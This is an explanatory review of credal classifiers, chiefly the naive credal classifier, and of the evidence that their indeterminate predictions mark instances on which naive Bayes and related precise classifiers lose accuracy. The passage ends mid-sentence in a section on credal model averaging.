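# Whether credal indeterminacy flags instances that are hard for precise classifiers

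## When does a credal classifier return several classes?

Classification assigns an object, called an instance, to one of a fixed list of classes based on its features. For example, a flower can be assigned to a species based on the length and width of its petals. A classifier is a program that learns to do this from training cases, whose classes are known. Most classifiers are precise, meaning that they use one probability distribution over the classes and always return the most probable class. A credal classifier uses a set of probability distributions and returns every class that the set does not rule out. Its prediction is determinate if one class remains, as is usually the case, and indeterminate if two or more remain.

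People who build credal classifiers also claim that indeterminate predictions fall on hard instances, meaning instances on which a precise classifier trained on the same data is wrong much more often than usual. If so, a hospital could use indeterminate predictions to decide which cases to pass to a doctor, a step known as deferral.

The naive credal classifier builds on a statistical method that Walley proposed in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) for drawing conclusions from counts without prior information. His model problem was predicting the colour of the next marble from an unknown bag. Zaffalon extended naive Bayes, a simple and popular precise classifier, to sets of distributions in *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (1999), then used Walley's method to learn those sets from data in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (2001). In *Learning Reliable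 Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (2008), Corani and Zaffalon introduced a second version, NCC2, which can also treat missing values conservatively, and compared it with naive Bayes on 18 public data sets. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) still lists the naive credal classifier among the principled ways to quantify uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

### Naive Bayes and its prior

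Naive Bayes scores a class by multiplying how common the class is by how common each observed feature value is within it. For an instance with feature values a₁ to aₖ, the score of class c is

P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × … × P(aₖ | c)

and dividing by the sum of the scores over all classes gives a probability. The multiplication is correct only if the features are independent of one another within each class. They rarely are, hence "naive". de Campos, Antonucci and Corani (2010), in *Classification with Imprecise Probability*, a set of teaching slides, note the result: naive Bayes often gives its favourite class a probability close to 1, although it picks the right class often enough to be useful.

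The probabilities come from counts. Write n for the number of training cases, n(c) for those of class c, and n(a, c) for those of class c with feature value a. The obvious estimate of P(a | c) is n(a, c)/n(c), but it breaks down when a value never occurred with a class in training, because one zero wipes out the whole product. The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that stands for one's beliefs before seeing the data. A Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for proportions, has the same effect as adding imaginary cases to the training set. It has a total weight s, which is the number of imaginary cases, and shares t(c), which set how those cases fall among the classes. The probability of class c is then

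(n(c) + s·t(c)) / (n + s)

Add-one smoothing, the textbook default, gives every class (and every feature value within a class) one imaginary case of its own.

De Campos and colleagues use a bag of red and blue marbles to argue that the uniform prior only looks neutral. Before anyone has drawn a marble, the prior gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so a person who trusts it will bet at even money on either. Someone who has counted equal numbers of both has a reason to accept that bet, but someone who has never looked inside does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace this objection to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who insisted that not knowing the chances is different from knowing them to be equal.

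In classification, the most probable class for some instances changes with the prior. These instances are called prior-dependent, and a single prior is not enough to identify them.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, keeps every way of sharing out the imaginary cases. It fixes s and lets each share take any value between 0 and 1, provided that the shares add up to 1. This gives a set of priors, and updating each of them on the data gives a set of posterior distributions. Either is a credal set, the general name for a set of probability distributions that stands in for a single one when the evidence does not pick one out. The probability of a class becomes an interval:

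from n(c)/(n + s) to (n(c) + s)/(n + s)

Before any draws, the interval for the probability of blue runs from 0 to 1, and the model supports no bet. de Campos and colleagues then suppose that 43 of 100 draws are blue. With s = 1, the interval narrows to 43/101 to 44/101, or about 42.6% to 43.6%.

The weight s has to stay fixed. If it could grow without limit, the lower end of the interval would fall towards 0 and the upper end would rise towards 1 whatever the data, and nobody could learn anything from the bag. Full ignorance is incompatible with learning, so Corani and Zaffalon speak of near-ignorance. Walley argued for a value of s between 1 and 2, and Corani and Zaffalon use 1 in their experiments.

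This adds only a little doubt. After two red marbles and no blue one, the probability of red ranges from 2/3 to 1, so red is already the more probable colour under every prior in the set, though few people would feel sure of the bag's contents after two draws. The model measures how much the answer depends on one imaginary case, which is a much weaker test than measuring how much two draws might mislead.

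### The dominance test

One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. The naive credal classifier, which replaces the single prior of naive Bayes with the imprecise Dirichlet model, drops every class that another class dominates and returns the rest unranked. With complete data, it returns several classes for all prior-dependent instances and no others. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) describes the same behaviour in credal versions of other classifiers.

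To check whether c′ dominates c″, one looks for the prior that is worst for c′ and asks whether c′ still comes out ahead. Under any one prior, the probability of c′ divided by that of c″ is

[(n(c″) + s·t(c″)) / (n(c′) + s·t(c′))]^(k−1) × ∏ⱼ (n(aⱼ, c′) + s·t(aⱼ, c′)) / (n(aⱼ, c″) + s·t(aⱼ, c″))

k is the number of features, and t(aⱼ, c) is the share of imaginary cases that belong to class c and have the value aⱼ. The exponent is k−1 because the size of a class appears once in the numerator of its score, in the class frequency, and k times in the denominator, in the frequencies of the feature values.

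The worst prior for c′ is easy to describe. Every imaginary case of class c″ has exactly the feature values of the instance, which helps c″ as much as possible. The remaining imaginary cases go to c′ but have other feature values, so they make c′ look less typical of the instance. One free number is left, the share t that goes to c″. Corani and Zaffalon prove that c′ dominates c″ exactly when

inf over 0 < t < 1 of [(n(c″) + st) / (n(c′) + s − st)]^(k−1) × ∏ⱼ n(aⱼ, c′) / (n(aⱼ, c″) + st) > 1

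("inf", the infimum, is the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches.) They also show that the expression is convex in t, so a simple numerical search finds the minimum. But if some n(aⱼ, c′) is zero, the infimum is 0 and c′ dominates nothing.

For example, suppose s = 1 and there are 50 training cases, 30 of class 1 and 20 of class 2, with two features of three values each. Instances A and B have the same value for the second feature, and that value occurred in 15 cases of class 1 and 10 of class 2. A's value for the first feature occurred once in class 1 and never in class 2, while B's occurred 19 times in class 1 and 9 times in class 2.

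Naive Bayes with add-one smoothing gives A and B the same probability of class 1, about 68%. For A, the score of class 1 is 31/52 × 2/33 × 16/33, or about 0.0175, and that of class 2 is 21/52 × 1/23 × 11/23, or about 0.0084. For B, both scores are ten times larger, so their ratio is the same.

The dominance test separates them. In both cases the expression falls steadily as t rises, so the infimum lies at t = 1:

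A: (21/30) × (1/1) × (15/11) ≈ 0.95

B: (21/30) × (19/10) × (15/11) ≈ 1.81

Class 1 dominates class 2 on B but not on A. The reverse test gives 0 for A and about 0.44 for B, so class 2 does not dominate class 1 on either.

| | First feature (class 1 against class 2) | Second feature | Naive Bayes, class 1 | Infimum | Range for class 1 | Classes returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 against 0 | 15 against 10 | 68% | 0.95 | 49% to 100% | both |
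| B | 19 against 9 | 15 against 10 | 68% | 1.81 | 64% to 70% | class 1 |

At t = 1, the worst prior is equivalent to one extra training case of class 2 that matches the instance on both features. Adding that case changes A's first count from 1 against 0 to 1 against 1, which is enough to put class 2 ahead on raw frequencies. B's first count changes from 19 against 9 to 19 against 10, and class 1 stays comfortably ahead. A is no closer a call than B under naive Bayes, but it rests on less data, so a single case could change the predicted class.

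### The interval and one half

The test is easier to picture with two classes. Each prior in the set gives class 1 a probability, and these probabilities form an interval. If the whole interval lies above one half, class 1 is more probable under every prior, and if it lies below, class 2 is. If the interval contains one half, the classifier returns both classes. It returns only class 1 for B, whose interval runs from about 64% to 70%, and both classes for A, whose interval runs from just under 49% to 100%.

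Interval-dominance is an alternative to the pairwise test, under which a class dominates another only if its lowest probability exceeds the other's highest. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) proves that the two criteria agree when there are two classes. With three or more they can differ, because a prior that raises the probability of one class may also raise that of its rival. The intervals can then overlap even though the first class is more probable under every prior, so interval-dominance tends to return more classes than the pairwise test.

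The credal classifier's contribution beyond naive Bayes depends on how the width of its interval varies between instances. Corani and Zaffalon point out that the naive Bayes probability usually lies inside the interval or close to it, so a high naive Bayes probability tends to put the whole interval above one half. If the width were the same for every instance, the credal classifier would be, in their words, "quite trivial", and naive Bayes with a threshold somewhat above one half could reproduce it.

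The width varies because the training set holds more information about some instances than others. de Campos and colleagues give a small example with five draws from two bags. Three draws come from the first bag, two of them blue, and two come from the second, both red. With s = 1 applied to each bag separately, the probability of blue ranges from 50% to 75% for the first bag and from 0% to 33% for the second, so the bag with fewer draws has the wider interval. A feature's values divide the training cases much as the bags divide the draws, so the estimates for an instance with a rare value use only a few cases.

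So a credal classifier can be indeterminate where naive Bayes is fairly confident, as on A, and determinate where naive Bayes is close to undecided. In the bag with 43 blue marbles out of 100, the whole interval for blue lies below one half, so the credal classifier predicts red without a flag, although the probability of red is about 57%.

### Kinds of difficulty

Someone who bets on red from that bag will lose about 43 times in 100 if the draws reflect its contents, and seeing a thousand more draws would not improve the odds much. The difficulty here comes from overlapping classes, meaning that instances with the same description can belong to different classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. The imprecise Dirichlet model does not measure it separately. Overlap affects whether the classifier returns several classes only by pulling the interval towards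 one half, where even a narrow interval may include one half.

Uncertainty can also come from scarce data. The relation between features and class may be clear, but the training set is too small to reveal it, and more cases would settle the question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. Walley designed his model for it, and the flag on A is an example. However, adding a feature can change one kind of uncertainty into the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. The second feature also makes the model harder to fit, so the learner needs more data. An instance that was hard because the classes overlapped can thus become hard because data are scarce, and the credal set reflects scarcity much better than overlap.

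Scarce training data can also make a credal classifier return several classes for instances that are not hard for a precise classifier. A class cannot dominate any other if one of the instance's feature values never occurred with it in training, even if it matches the instance on thirty other features. de Campos and colleagues call this the feature problem. In their class problem, a class with no training cases often stays in the output because the extreme priors let it fit any instance perfectly. They report that naive Bayes can be accurate on instances flagged for either reason, and conclude that such instances are not really difficult.

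Missing values make an instance hard to classify because the missing value may be the one that would have decided the class. Naive Bayes leaves the missing feature out of the product. That is sound if values are missing at random (MAR), which means that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given what is observed. Under the same assumption, the naive credal classifier also leaves the feature out, so the credal set does not reflect the values the feature might have had. NCC2 can drop the assumption and allow for every possible value, which makes it much more cautious.

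A credal set cannot reveal that an assumption shared by all its distributions is wrong. In the naive credal classifier, every distribution treats the features as independent within each class. Suppose that, in the same 30 and 20 training cases, a feature value occurred in 10 cases of each class. With this feature alone, the infimum is 10/11 in both directions, and the classifier rightly returns both classes. If the data file contains the same feature twice, under two names, the copy adds no information, but the classifier counts the evidence twice. The infimum for class 2 against class 1 becomes (31/20) × (10/11) × (10/11), about 1.28, and the classifier returns class 2 alone, so the false independence assumption has removed a correct flag. Real data sets seldom contain exact copies, but they often contain features that nearly repeat one another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard this kind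 of model uncertainty as very difficult to capture, and they add that nearly all inference from data assumes that the model is valid.

The remaining difficulty is data unlike the training data. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a river changes course, the old counts no longer describe the new instances. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that such a change makes it difficult, if not impossible, to assess uncertainty, because the assessment assumes that the future resembles the past. A credal classifier detects some of these changes, but only by accident. If the new instances have feature values that were rare in training, their counts are low and their intervals wide, so the classifier returns several classes. If familiar values now go with a different class, the counts are high but out of date, and the classifier still returns one class.

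### Why the flags thin out as data accumulate

In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the width of the interval for a class is s/(n + s). With s = 1, that is about 9 percentage points after 10 cases, 1 point after 100 and a tenth of a point after 1,000. The number of imaginary cases, s, stays fixed as the number of real cases, n, grows, so the choice of prior matters less. Corani and Zaffalon state more generally that imprecision that comes only from the prior strictly decreases as the training set grows. Among their 18 data sets, the classifier that treated missing values as missing at random (MAR) was by far the least determinate on one with about 100 training cases and seven classes.

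Whether the classifier returns several classes for a single instance, however, depends on how many training cases share its feature values. Suppose the training set in the example grows tenfold, to 300 and 200 cases, and all the other counts grow with it. If A's first value now occurs 10 times in class 1 and still never in class 2, the infimum rises from 0.95 to nearly 10 and the classifier returns a single class. If the value is so rare that it has still occurred only once, the infimum is 0.995 and the classifier still returns both classes. Consistent with this, de Campos and colleagues find prior-dependent instances in large data sets too, though fewer of them.

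A naive Bayes classifier trained on a very large sample will still make mistakes because of class overlap and a false independence assumption. The share of its mistakes that the prior can explain should shrink as the sample grows, so prior-driven flags should catch a larger share of the errors on small data sets than on large ones. Flags that come from a conservative treatment of missing values need not become rarer as the data grow, because adding cases does not fill in the missing values.

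### How researchers measure it

The obvious score for a precise classifier is its accuracy, the percentage of instances it classifies correctly. A credal classifier needs several scores, and Corani and Zaffalon use four. Determinacy is the percentage of instances that receive a single class. Single accuracy is the accuracy on those instances. Set-accuracy is the percentage of indeterminate predictions that contain the true class. Output size is the average number of classes in an indeterminate prediction. Set-accuracy means little without output size, since a classifier that always returned every class would score 100%. With only two classes, neither measure is informative, because every indeterminate prediction contains both classes and cannot be wrong.

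None of the four shows whether indeterminacy picks out hard instances. To test this, Corani and Zaffalon train a precise classifier, naive Bayes, on the same data as the credal classifier. They then compare the accuracy of naive Bayes on the test instances where the credal classifier is determinate (unflagged) with its accuracy on those where it is indeterminate (flagged). The accuracy on the unflagged instances is in practice equal to the credal classifier's single accuracy, because the two classifiers almost always agree when the credal one is determinate. In their experiments, naive Bayes was less accurate on the flagged instances in every data set, which is the evidence that indeterminacy picks out hard instances.

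Overall accuracy hides this gap because it is a weighted average of the accuracies on flagged and unflagged instances. If a credal classifier flags 10% of the instances, and naive Bayes gets 85% of the unflagged ones and 50% of the flagged ones right, the overall accuracy of naive Bayes is 81.5%.

An accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged instances has two possible explanations. The flagged instances may be hard because they are backed by little data, which naive Bayes probabilities do not reflect. Or they may be hard only because most of them have naive Bayes probabilities near one half, in which case those probabilities would have identified them anyway. Corani and Zaffalon therefore also compared flagged and unflagged instances with similar naive Bayes probabilities. This is a harder test for the flag, because a threshold on the naive Bayes probability cannot separate instances with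 the same probability.

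## How much accuracy does naive Bayes lose on flagged benchmark instances?

Naive Bayes loses about 35 percentage points on average. In Corani and Zaffalon's 2008 experiments on 18 data sets, it correctly classified an average of 83.2% of the unflagged instances and 48.4% of the flagged ones. The loss on individual data sets ranged from 9 to 63 points, with some figures based on hundreds of flagged instances and others on a handful.

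### The 18-data-set experiment

The data sets came from the UCI repository, a public collection for comparing classifiers, and had no missing values. They include images of capital letters, spam e-mails, chemical analyses of glass and small artificial puzzles. The naive credal classifier needs features with a limited number of values, so Corani and Zaffalon used the full data set to cut each numerical feature into ranges, placing the cuts where they best separated the classes. They then split each data set once into a training half and a test half, and deleted 5% of the feature values at random from both. They trained naive Bayes and the credal classifier on the training half and ran both on the test half. They repeated the deletion, training and testing 100 times with the same split. Naive Bayes used the Laplace prior, the add-one smoothing described above.

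They deleted values because much of their paper is about missing data. In the results that matter here, the credal classifier assumes that values are missing at random (MAR), so only the choice of prior can make it return several classes. (When it allows for every possible value instead, it flags about two thirds of the instances, and naive Bayes does much better on them.)

The MAR version had a determinacy of 91.1%, so it flagged about one instance in eleven. On the ten data sets with more than two classes (8.8 on average), a flagged prediction contained 2.6 classes on average and included the true one 84% of the time. Corani and Zaffalon also tried deletions that break the MAR assumption, removing values from one half of each feature's range in training and from the other half in testing. The MAR version's results were nearly the same, with naive Bayes scoring 83.5% on unflagged instances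 and 48.0% on flagged ones.

The table shows six of the 18 data sets, with standard deviations across the 100 runs in brackets, in percentage points. The last column approximates the accuracy of picking at random from the classes returned, calculated as the set-accuracy divided by the average number of classes.

| Data set | Classes | Share flagged | Naive Bayes, unflagged | Naive Bayes, flagged | Random pick from the returned classes |
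|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 26 | 8.4% | 77.0% | 22.0% (1.2) | 21% |
| pendigits | 10 | 3.7% | 89.5% | 26.7% (2.7) | 33% |
| segment | 7 | 10.7% | 95.6% | 52.5% (3.9) | 26% |
| glass | 6 | 47.9% | 80.4% | 53.6% (3.9) | 33% |
| spambase | 2 | 0.5% | 89.4% | 31% (13.4) | 50% |
| monks3 | 2 | 0.8% | 95.6% | 64% (25) | 50% |

(Corani and Zaffalon's text gives glass seven classes, but their table of results gives it six.)

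### How bad is 48%?

In a data set with two classes, a flagged instance is one where the credal classifier could not choose between them. If these instances really are undecided, naive Bayes should score about 50% on them. Eight of the 18 data sets have two classes, and naive Bayes averages just under 50% on their flagged instances, compared with between 63% and 96% on their unflagged ones. This is good evidence for the flag, but it also means that the size of the drop depends mostly on naive Bayes's accuracy on the unflagged instances. On monks2 that accuracy is only 63.4%, and the drop is the smallest of the 18, at just under 9 points.

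With more classes, a random pick from the returned set is a more useful yardstick. On letter, the returned set holds 2.7 letters on average and contains the right one 57.7% of the time, so a random pick would be right about 21% of the time. Naive Bayes manages 22%. Once the credal classifier has narrowed the choice to two or three letters, the naive Bayes favourite adds almost nothing. On pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, it does worse than a random pick. (Dividing by the average size understates the random score a little, which only strengthens the point.)

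On segment and glass, by contrast, naive Bayes is right on more than half of the flagged instances, well above the random score. On ecoli and nursery, it is right on about two thirds of the flagged instances, against roughly 24% and 39% for a random pick. These instances are harder than the unflagged ones, but the first choice of naive Bayes is still useful, and a user who sees only an unranked set of classes loses it.

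Letter instances can also be harder than a flag suggests, since the credal classifier ruled out the true letter in 42% of the flagged cases. A likely cause is the independence assumption, which measurements taken from the same image are bound to violate. The classifier flagged 8.4% of the test half, which is surprisingly many given that about 10,000 of the data set's 20,000 instances were available for training. With 26 classes and about ten ranges per feature, however, many combinations of class and feature value remain rare even in a training set of that size.

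### "On every data set, with no exception"

Corani and Zaffalon write that the drop appears "on every data set, with no exception". Their averages show a drop on all 18 data sets, and 17 of the drops are larger than 20 points. If rises and drops were equally likely, 18 drops out of 18 would happen by chance about once in 262,000 tries, so the direction of the effect is not in serious doubt.

The size of the accuracy drop on a given data set is often much less certain. Corani and Zaffalon say that the drop is well above twice the standard deviation in most cases (15 of 18, according to the table in their appendix). The exceptions are monks2, monks3 and sonar. On monks3 the credal classifier flagged fewer than 1% of instances, and the accuracy of naive Bayes on those had a standard deviation of 25 points. That is about what four flagged instances per run would produce, since √(0.64 × 0.36 /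 4) is 0.24. Spect has 267 instances, so the test half has about 133, and the 9.2% flagged come to about 12. The reported accuracy of 44% then means that naive Bayes got about five of them right.

Averaging over 100 runs does not solve this problem. Different values are missing in each run, but the test half always contains the same instances, so an odd instance that the classifier flags in most runs affects the results of most runs. The standard deviations reflect only the deletions and leave out the variation between splits, which could easily be larger on a small data set. This hardly matters on letter and pendigits, where the credal classifier flags roughly 840 and 200 instances per run and accuracy drops by 55 and 63 points. It matters a great deal on spambase. An accuracy of 31% on the flagged instances of a two-class problem would mean that reversing the naive Bayes prediction does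 better, but 31% is only about 1.4 standard deviations below 50%, and the standard deviation is probably too small.

The overall average of 48.4% also weights monks3 and letter equally, although letter has far more flagged instances. Pooling the instances of all 18 data sets would lower the average towards letter's 22%.

Placing the cuts on the full data set is a smaller flaw, which lets information about the test classes leak into the features. Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge a slight optimistic bias and reply that both classifiers benefit equally. That is a fair answer for comparing classifiers, but here the comparison is between two groups of instances, and the leak may help one group more than the other. Corani and Zaffalon did not measure this, though the leak seems unlikely to produce a gap of 35 points.

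Corani and Zaffalon used a sounder design for a nineteenth data set, eucalyptus. They ran ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the rest is used for training. The data set also had real missing values, about 3% of the total. The MAR version was determinate on 91.8% of instances and 64.2% accurate on those, while naive Bayes was 62.4% accurate overall. These figures imply an accuracy of about 42% on the flagged instances, so the drop appears here too. The drop reverses when the credal classifier treats missing values conservatively, so the claim of "no exception" holds for the 18 data sets but not for everything in the paper.

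### A credal set without a prior

The drop in accuracy might depend on the imprecise Dirichlet model. One can test this by building the credal set another way and checking whether naive Bayes still does badly on the flagged instances. Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) did this in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, with a method that uses no prior.

Their classifier considers every possible setting of the class and feature frequencies in naive Bayes and computes the likelihood of each, which is how probable the training data would be if those frequencies were the true ones. It keeps the settings whose likelihood is at least α times the highest likelihood, where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the best-fitting setting remains, and at α = 0 every setting remains and the classifier learns nothing. It then applies the same dominance test as before to the remaining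 settings.

This kind of doubt decreases more slowly with more data than doubt about the prior. Suppose half the marbles drawn from a bag are blue. With α = 0.85, the likelihood interval for the probability of blue runs from about 41% to 59% after 10 draws and from 47% to 53% after 100. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a similar 42% to 58% after 10 draws, but 49% to 51% after 100. The likelihood interval narrows with the square root of the number of draws, as sampling error does, while the Dirichlet interval narrows in proportion to the number of draws.

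Antonucci and colleagues also address the feature problem, which arises when a feature value never occurred with a class in training. In their example, two classes have 50 training cases each. The first always occurs with the instance's value for feature 1 and never with its value for feature 2. The second occurs once with each of these values. The original naive credal classifier returns both classes. The likelihood-based one treats the new instance as one more training case of unknown class, which discards settings that make such an instance nearly impossible. It returns only the first class whenever α is at least 0.22, and naive Bayes with a uniform prior makes the same choice. For a fair comparison, Antonucci and colleagues used a repaired naive credal classifier that narrows the set of priors by an amount ε, so that no class or feature value has a share of zero. The repaired classifier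 is the same as the original when ε is 0 and the same as naive Bayes when ε is 1.

The first tests of both methods used artificial data with two classes and ten two-valued features, generated to be independent within each class. There were 600 experiments for each training-set size, each tested on 10,000 fresh instances to avoid tiny flagged groups. With 25 training cases and ε = 0.25, the naive credal classifier flagged 9.9% of the instances, and naive Bayes scored 90.4% on the unflagged ones and 54.5% on the flagged ones. With 100 training cases, it flagged only 2.1%, and the scores were 90.5% and 51.2%. Flags became much rarer with more training data, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on the flagged instances stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When α was set so that the likelihood-based classifier flagged about as many instances, naive Bayes scored 52.8% and 51.4% on the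 ones it flagged.

Antonucci and colleagues then tested nine two-class UCI data sets with between 57 and 3,000 instances. With ε = 0.05, naive Bayes scored 84.2% on the instances that the naive credal classifier left unflagged and 53.1% on those it flagged. For the likelihood-based classifier with α = 0.75, which they chose by trial and error, the scores were 85.5% and 57.6%. The likelihood-based classifier flagged 5.7% of instances, compared with 3.7% for the naive credal classifier, and the extra instances seem to have been easier. When the two methods flagged about the same number, all the scores were nearly identical. Antonucci and colleagues infer from this that both methods flag roughly the same instances, which is plausible, but they do not report how many flagged instances the methods share.

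They print separate results for three of the nine data sets. On Haberman, which records whether patients survived surgery, naive Bayes falls from 73.3% accuracy on unflagged instances to 45.6% on flagged ones, close to the fall from 74.2% to 47% in the 2008 study. On hepatitis, two columns appear to have been swapped, and naive Bayes evidently falls from 85.7% to 60.3%, not to the printed 84.0%. The 60.3% is printed as discounted accuracy, which gives a returned set of k classes a credit of 1/k if it contains the true class and nothing otherwise. With two classes and a determinacy of 95.3%, discounted accuracy has to be 0.953 × 85.7 + 0.047 × 50, or 84.0%.

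Small groups are a problem here too. At an average determinacy of 96.3%, a data set of 57 instances would have about two flagged instances, and the table gives no standard deviations. Antonucci and colleagues also call averaging over data sets questionable. Their artificial data are therefore stronger evidence, although those experiments cover only small training sets and use data that satisfy naive Bayes's independence assumption, which real data rarely do.

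### Later versions of the classifier

Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*, had a better design for testing the drop. They used 34 data sets with at least three classes, repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, and placed the cuts using only the training data. But they reported set sizes and the accuracy of the credal classifiers, not naive Bayes's accuracy on flagged instances. Moral-García, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Imprecise Classification method that weights instances using the error costs*, gave more weight to training cases that are costly to misclassify. They reported determinacy, set size and the cost of errors, but not naive Bayes's accuracy on flagged instances either.

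The 2021 determinacy figures still help show how far the 2008 result generalises. Eight of the larger data sets appear in both studies, and the original naive credal classifier is slightly more determinate on all eight in the later one, as expected when it trains on nine tenths of the data instead of half. On letter, for example, determinacy rises from 91.6% to 94.7%. But determinacy averages only 60% over all the data sets in the later study. The classifier flags every instance on three small data sets (autos, flags and sponge) and 99.7% of instances on anneal, which has 898 instances and 38 features. Some of this indeterminacy may come from the implementation, which bounds each frequency separately instead of searching for a single worst prior and so can only add classes to the predicted set.

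On anneal, the flags are almost useless as a sign of difficulty. The Extreme Prior version, which Moral-García and colleagues designed to be less cautious, returns a single class for 99.2% of the same instances and is right on about 98% of those. If a classifier flags nearly everything, the accuracy of naive Bayes on the flagged instances is essentially its overall accuracy, so no drop can appear. None of the 18 data sets from 2008 is such a case, since the MAR version left half the instances unflagged even on glass, the least determinate of them.

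The Extreme Prior version avoids the feature problem by using the lowest and highest possible class frequencies to estimate how common a feature value is. A value that never occurred with a class therefore no longer gets an estimate of zero. Average determinacy rises to 91.5%, and flagged instances receive an average of 2.1 classes instead of 4.5. Accuracy on instances that receive a single class falls from 86.9% to 81.7%, as one would expect if some of the dropped flags had been justified.

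The worked example from Moral-García and colleagues may contain one of these. Of 50 training cases, 48 belong to class 1 and 2 to class 2. The new instance's first feature value never occurred in class 1 and occurred once in class 2, and its second feature value occurred 33 times in class 1 and once in class 2. The original classifier returns both classes. The Extreme Prior version returns only class 1, which Moral-García and colleagues consider more sensible. But naive Bayes with add-one smoothing gives class 2 a probability of about 53%, so this is close to a tie and the original flag seems right. The example also shows that the new version can return a single class that differs from the naive Bayes prediction. Its accuracy on unflagged instances therefore can't be used in place of naive Bayes accuracy, although that substitution was valid in the 2008 study.

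## Do other precise classifiers lose accuracy in the same way?

Every precise classifier that researchers have tested this way is less accurate on flagged instances, usually by about 30 to 40 percentage points. But each was the precise counterpart of the credal classifier that flagged the instances, as naive Bayes is of the naive credal classifier. Researchers have done much less work on whether flags also predict the errors of unrelated classifiers.

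The naive credal classifier uses a single model and varies its parameters, which are the class and feature frequencies. Other credal classifiers estimate the parameters in a single way and vary the prior probabilities of several models. Parameters are uncertain when counts are small, and the choice of model is uncertain when the data are not enough to determine which one is right.

### Doubt about the parameters

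In *Robust Texture Recognition Using Credal Classifiers*, Corani, Giusti and colleagues (2010) ran naive Bayes and the naive credal classifier on 4,500 images of 24 surface textures. For each pixel, they compared its grey level with those of 16 points on a circle around it and converted the result into one of 18 codes. Each feature is the share of an image's pixels that have a given code.

In ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, naive Bayes was right on 94% of the unflagged images and 56% of the flagged ones. The credal classifier flagged about 5% of the images. It returned 2.5 textures for them on average, and the true one was among these about 85% of the time. Since each flagged image had at least two returned textures, picking one at random would be right at most 42.5% of the time. Naive Bayes did better than that, so the figures don't support Corani and colleagues' description of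 it as almost guessing at random among the returned textures. Its prediction is still useful here, as it was on the segment and glass datasets.

Corani and colleagues also drew smaller samples of 50 to 1,000 images. In samples of 50, about two images per texture, the credal classifier flagged 79% of the images and returned 13 textures on average. In samples of 100, it flagged 33% and returned seven. Naive Bayes did much worse on the flagged images than on the others at every sample size, although they chart these accuracies without printing the numbers.

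They then made the images worse, in the training and test sets alike. Blur changed little. Noise and cropping changed a great deal:

| Degradation | Share flagged | Naive Bayes, unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, from none added to the heaviest | 8% to 23% | 92% to 28% |
| Cropping, from the full image to 1/64 of its area | 10% (at 1/8 of the area) to 18% | 93% to 32% |

(Elsewhere they put the share flagged without added noise at 5%, not 8%.)

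With the heaviest noise, the credal classifier left 77% of the images unflagged, returning a single texture for each, and that texture was wrong 72% of the time. The unflagged images were therefore not easy, and because accuracy on them was only 28%, it could have been at most 28 points lower on the flagged ones. Noise had made the textures overlap, and a set of priors reflects overlap poorly. The classifier did flag three times as many images, which Corani and colleagues had not designed it to do, but errors on the unflagged images rose ninefold. They suggest that it flagged more images because noise makes naive Bayes probabilities less extreme, so that a change of prior can more easily reverse the prediction.

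When they trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones, accuracy fell quickly. They do not report how many of the blurred images the credal classifier flagged, so we can't tell from this experiment whether flags would warn a user whose camera had drifted out of focus.

Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams*, used a model even less like naive Bayes. A probabilistic sentential decision diagram is a logic circuit with probabilities attached to its branches. The circuit encodes rules about the variables, and any combination of values that breaks a rule has probability zero. The credal version keeps the circuit and replaces the probabilities with intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model, with s = 1. A probability deep in the circuit applies only to cases that satisfy every condition on the way to it. Even in a large data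 set, few training cases may do so, just as few may have a rare feature value.

Mattei and colleagues ran their test on simulated digits on a seven-segment display, the kind found on digital clocks. A control unit switches on the segments for a digit, and each of these fails to light with a fixed probability, which they varied between 5% and 40%. The classifier uses the pattern of lit segments to predict whether the control unit had switched on each segment. They trained it on 10 to 100 digits and tested it on 140 others. Higher failure rates led to more flags, but the precise diagram's accuracy on unflagged segments stayed very close to 100%. Its accuracy on flagged segments was lower, but they give it only in charts. They found the same pattern when they predicted whole digits.

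Part of this success follows from the rules. A segment cannot be lit unless the control unit switched it on, so every distribution in the credal set assigns probability 1 to a lit segment having been switched on. Predictions for lit segments are therefore always determinate and correct. The dark segments are the difficult ones. For example, a 7 whose top segment has failed looks exactly like a 1.

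The display and the noisy textures gave opposite results on unflagged instances, probably because the models differ in how well they fit their data. The simulated digits follow the circuit's rules exactly. The 18 texture features are shares of the same pixels, so they violate the independence assumption of naive Bayes. Corani and colleagues report that naive Bayes usually gives the most probable texture a probability above 95%. Changing the prior rarely reverses a prediction that extreme, even when it is wrong.

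### Doubt about the model

Naive Bayes uses every feature, including those unrelated to the class. With 20 features, leaving out any combination of them gives about a million possible models. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of all these models instead of choosing one, and weights each prediction by the model's probability given the data. This requires a prior over the models, and the usual prior gives each feature an even chance of being included.

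Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Credal Model Averaging*, replaced the even chance with every value from 0.00001 to 0.99999, separately for each feature. The full range from 0 to 1 would again rule out learning. They kept a single Dirichlet prior for the frequencies, so the credal set represents doubt only about the model.

To test whether class 1 dominates class 2, the classifier again looks for the worst prior. This prior includes the features that favour class 2 and excludes those that favour class 1, as far as the bounds allow. Suppose half the training cases belong to each class, and the instance has a feature value that occurs in 60% of class 1 and 30% of class 2, or 45% overall. The feature then multiplies the odds on class 1 by

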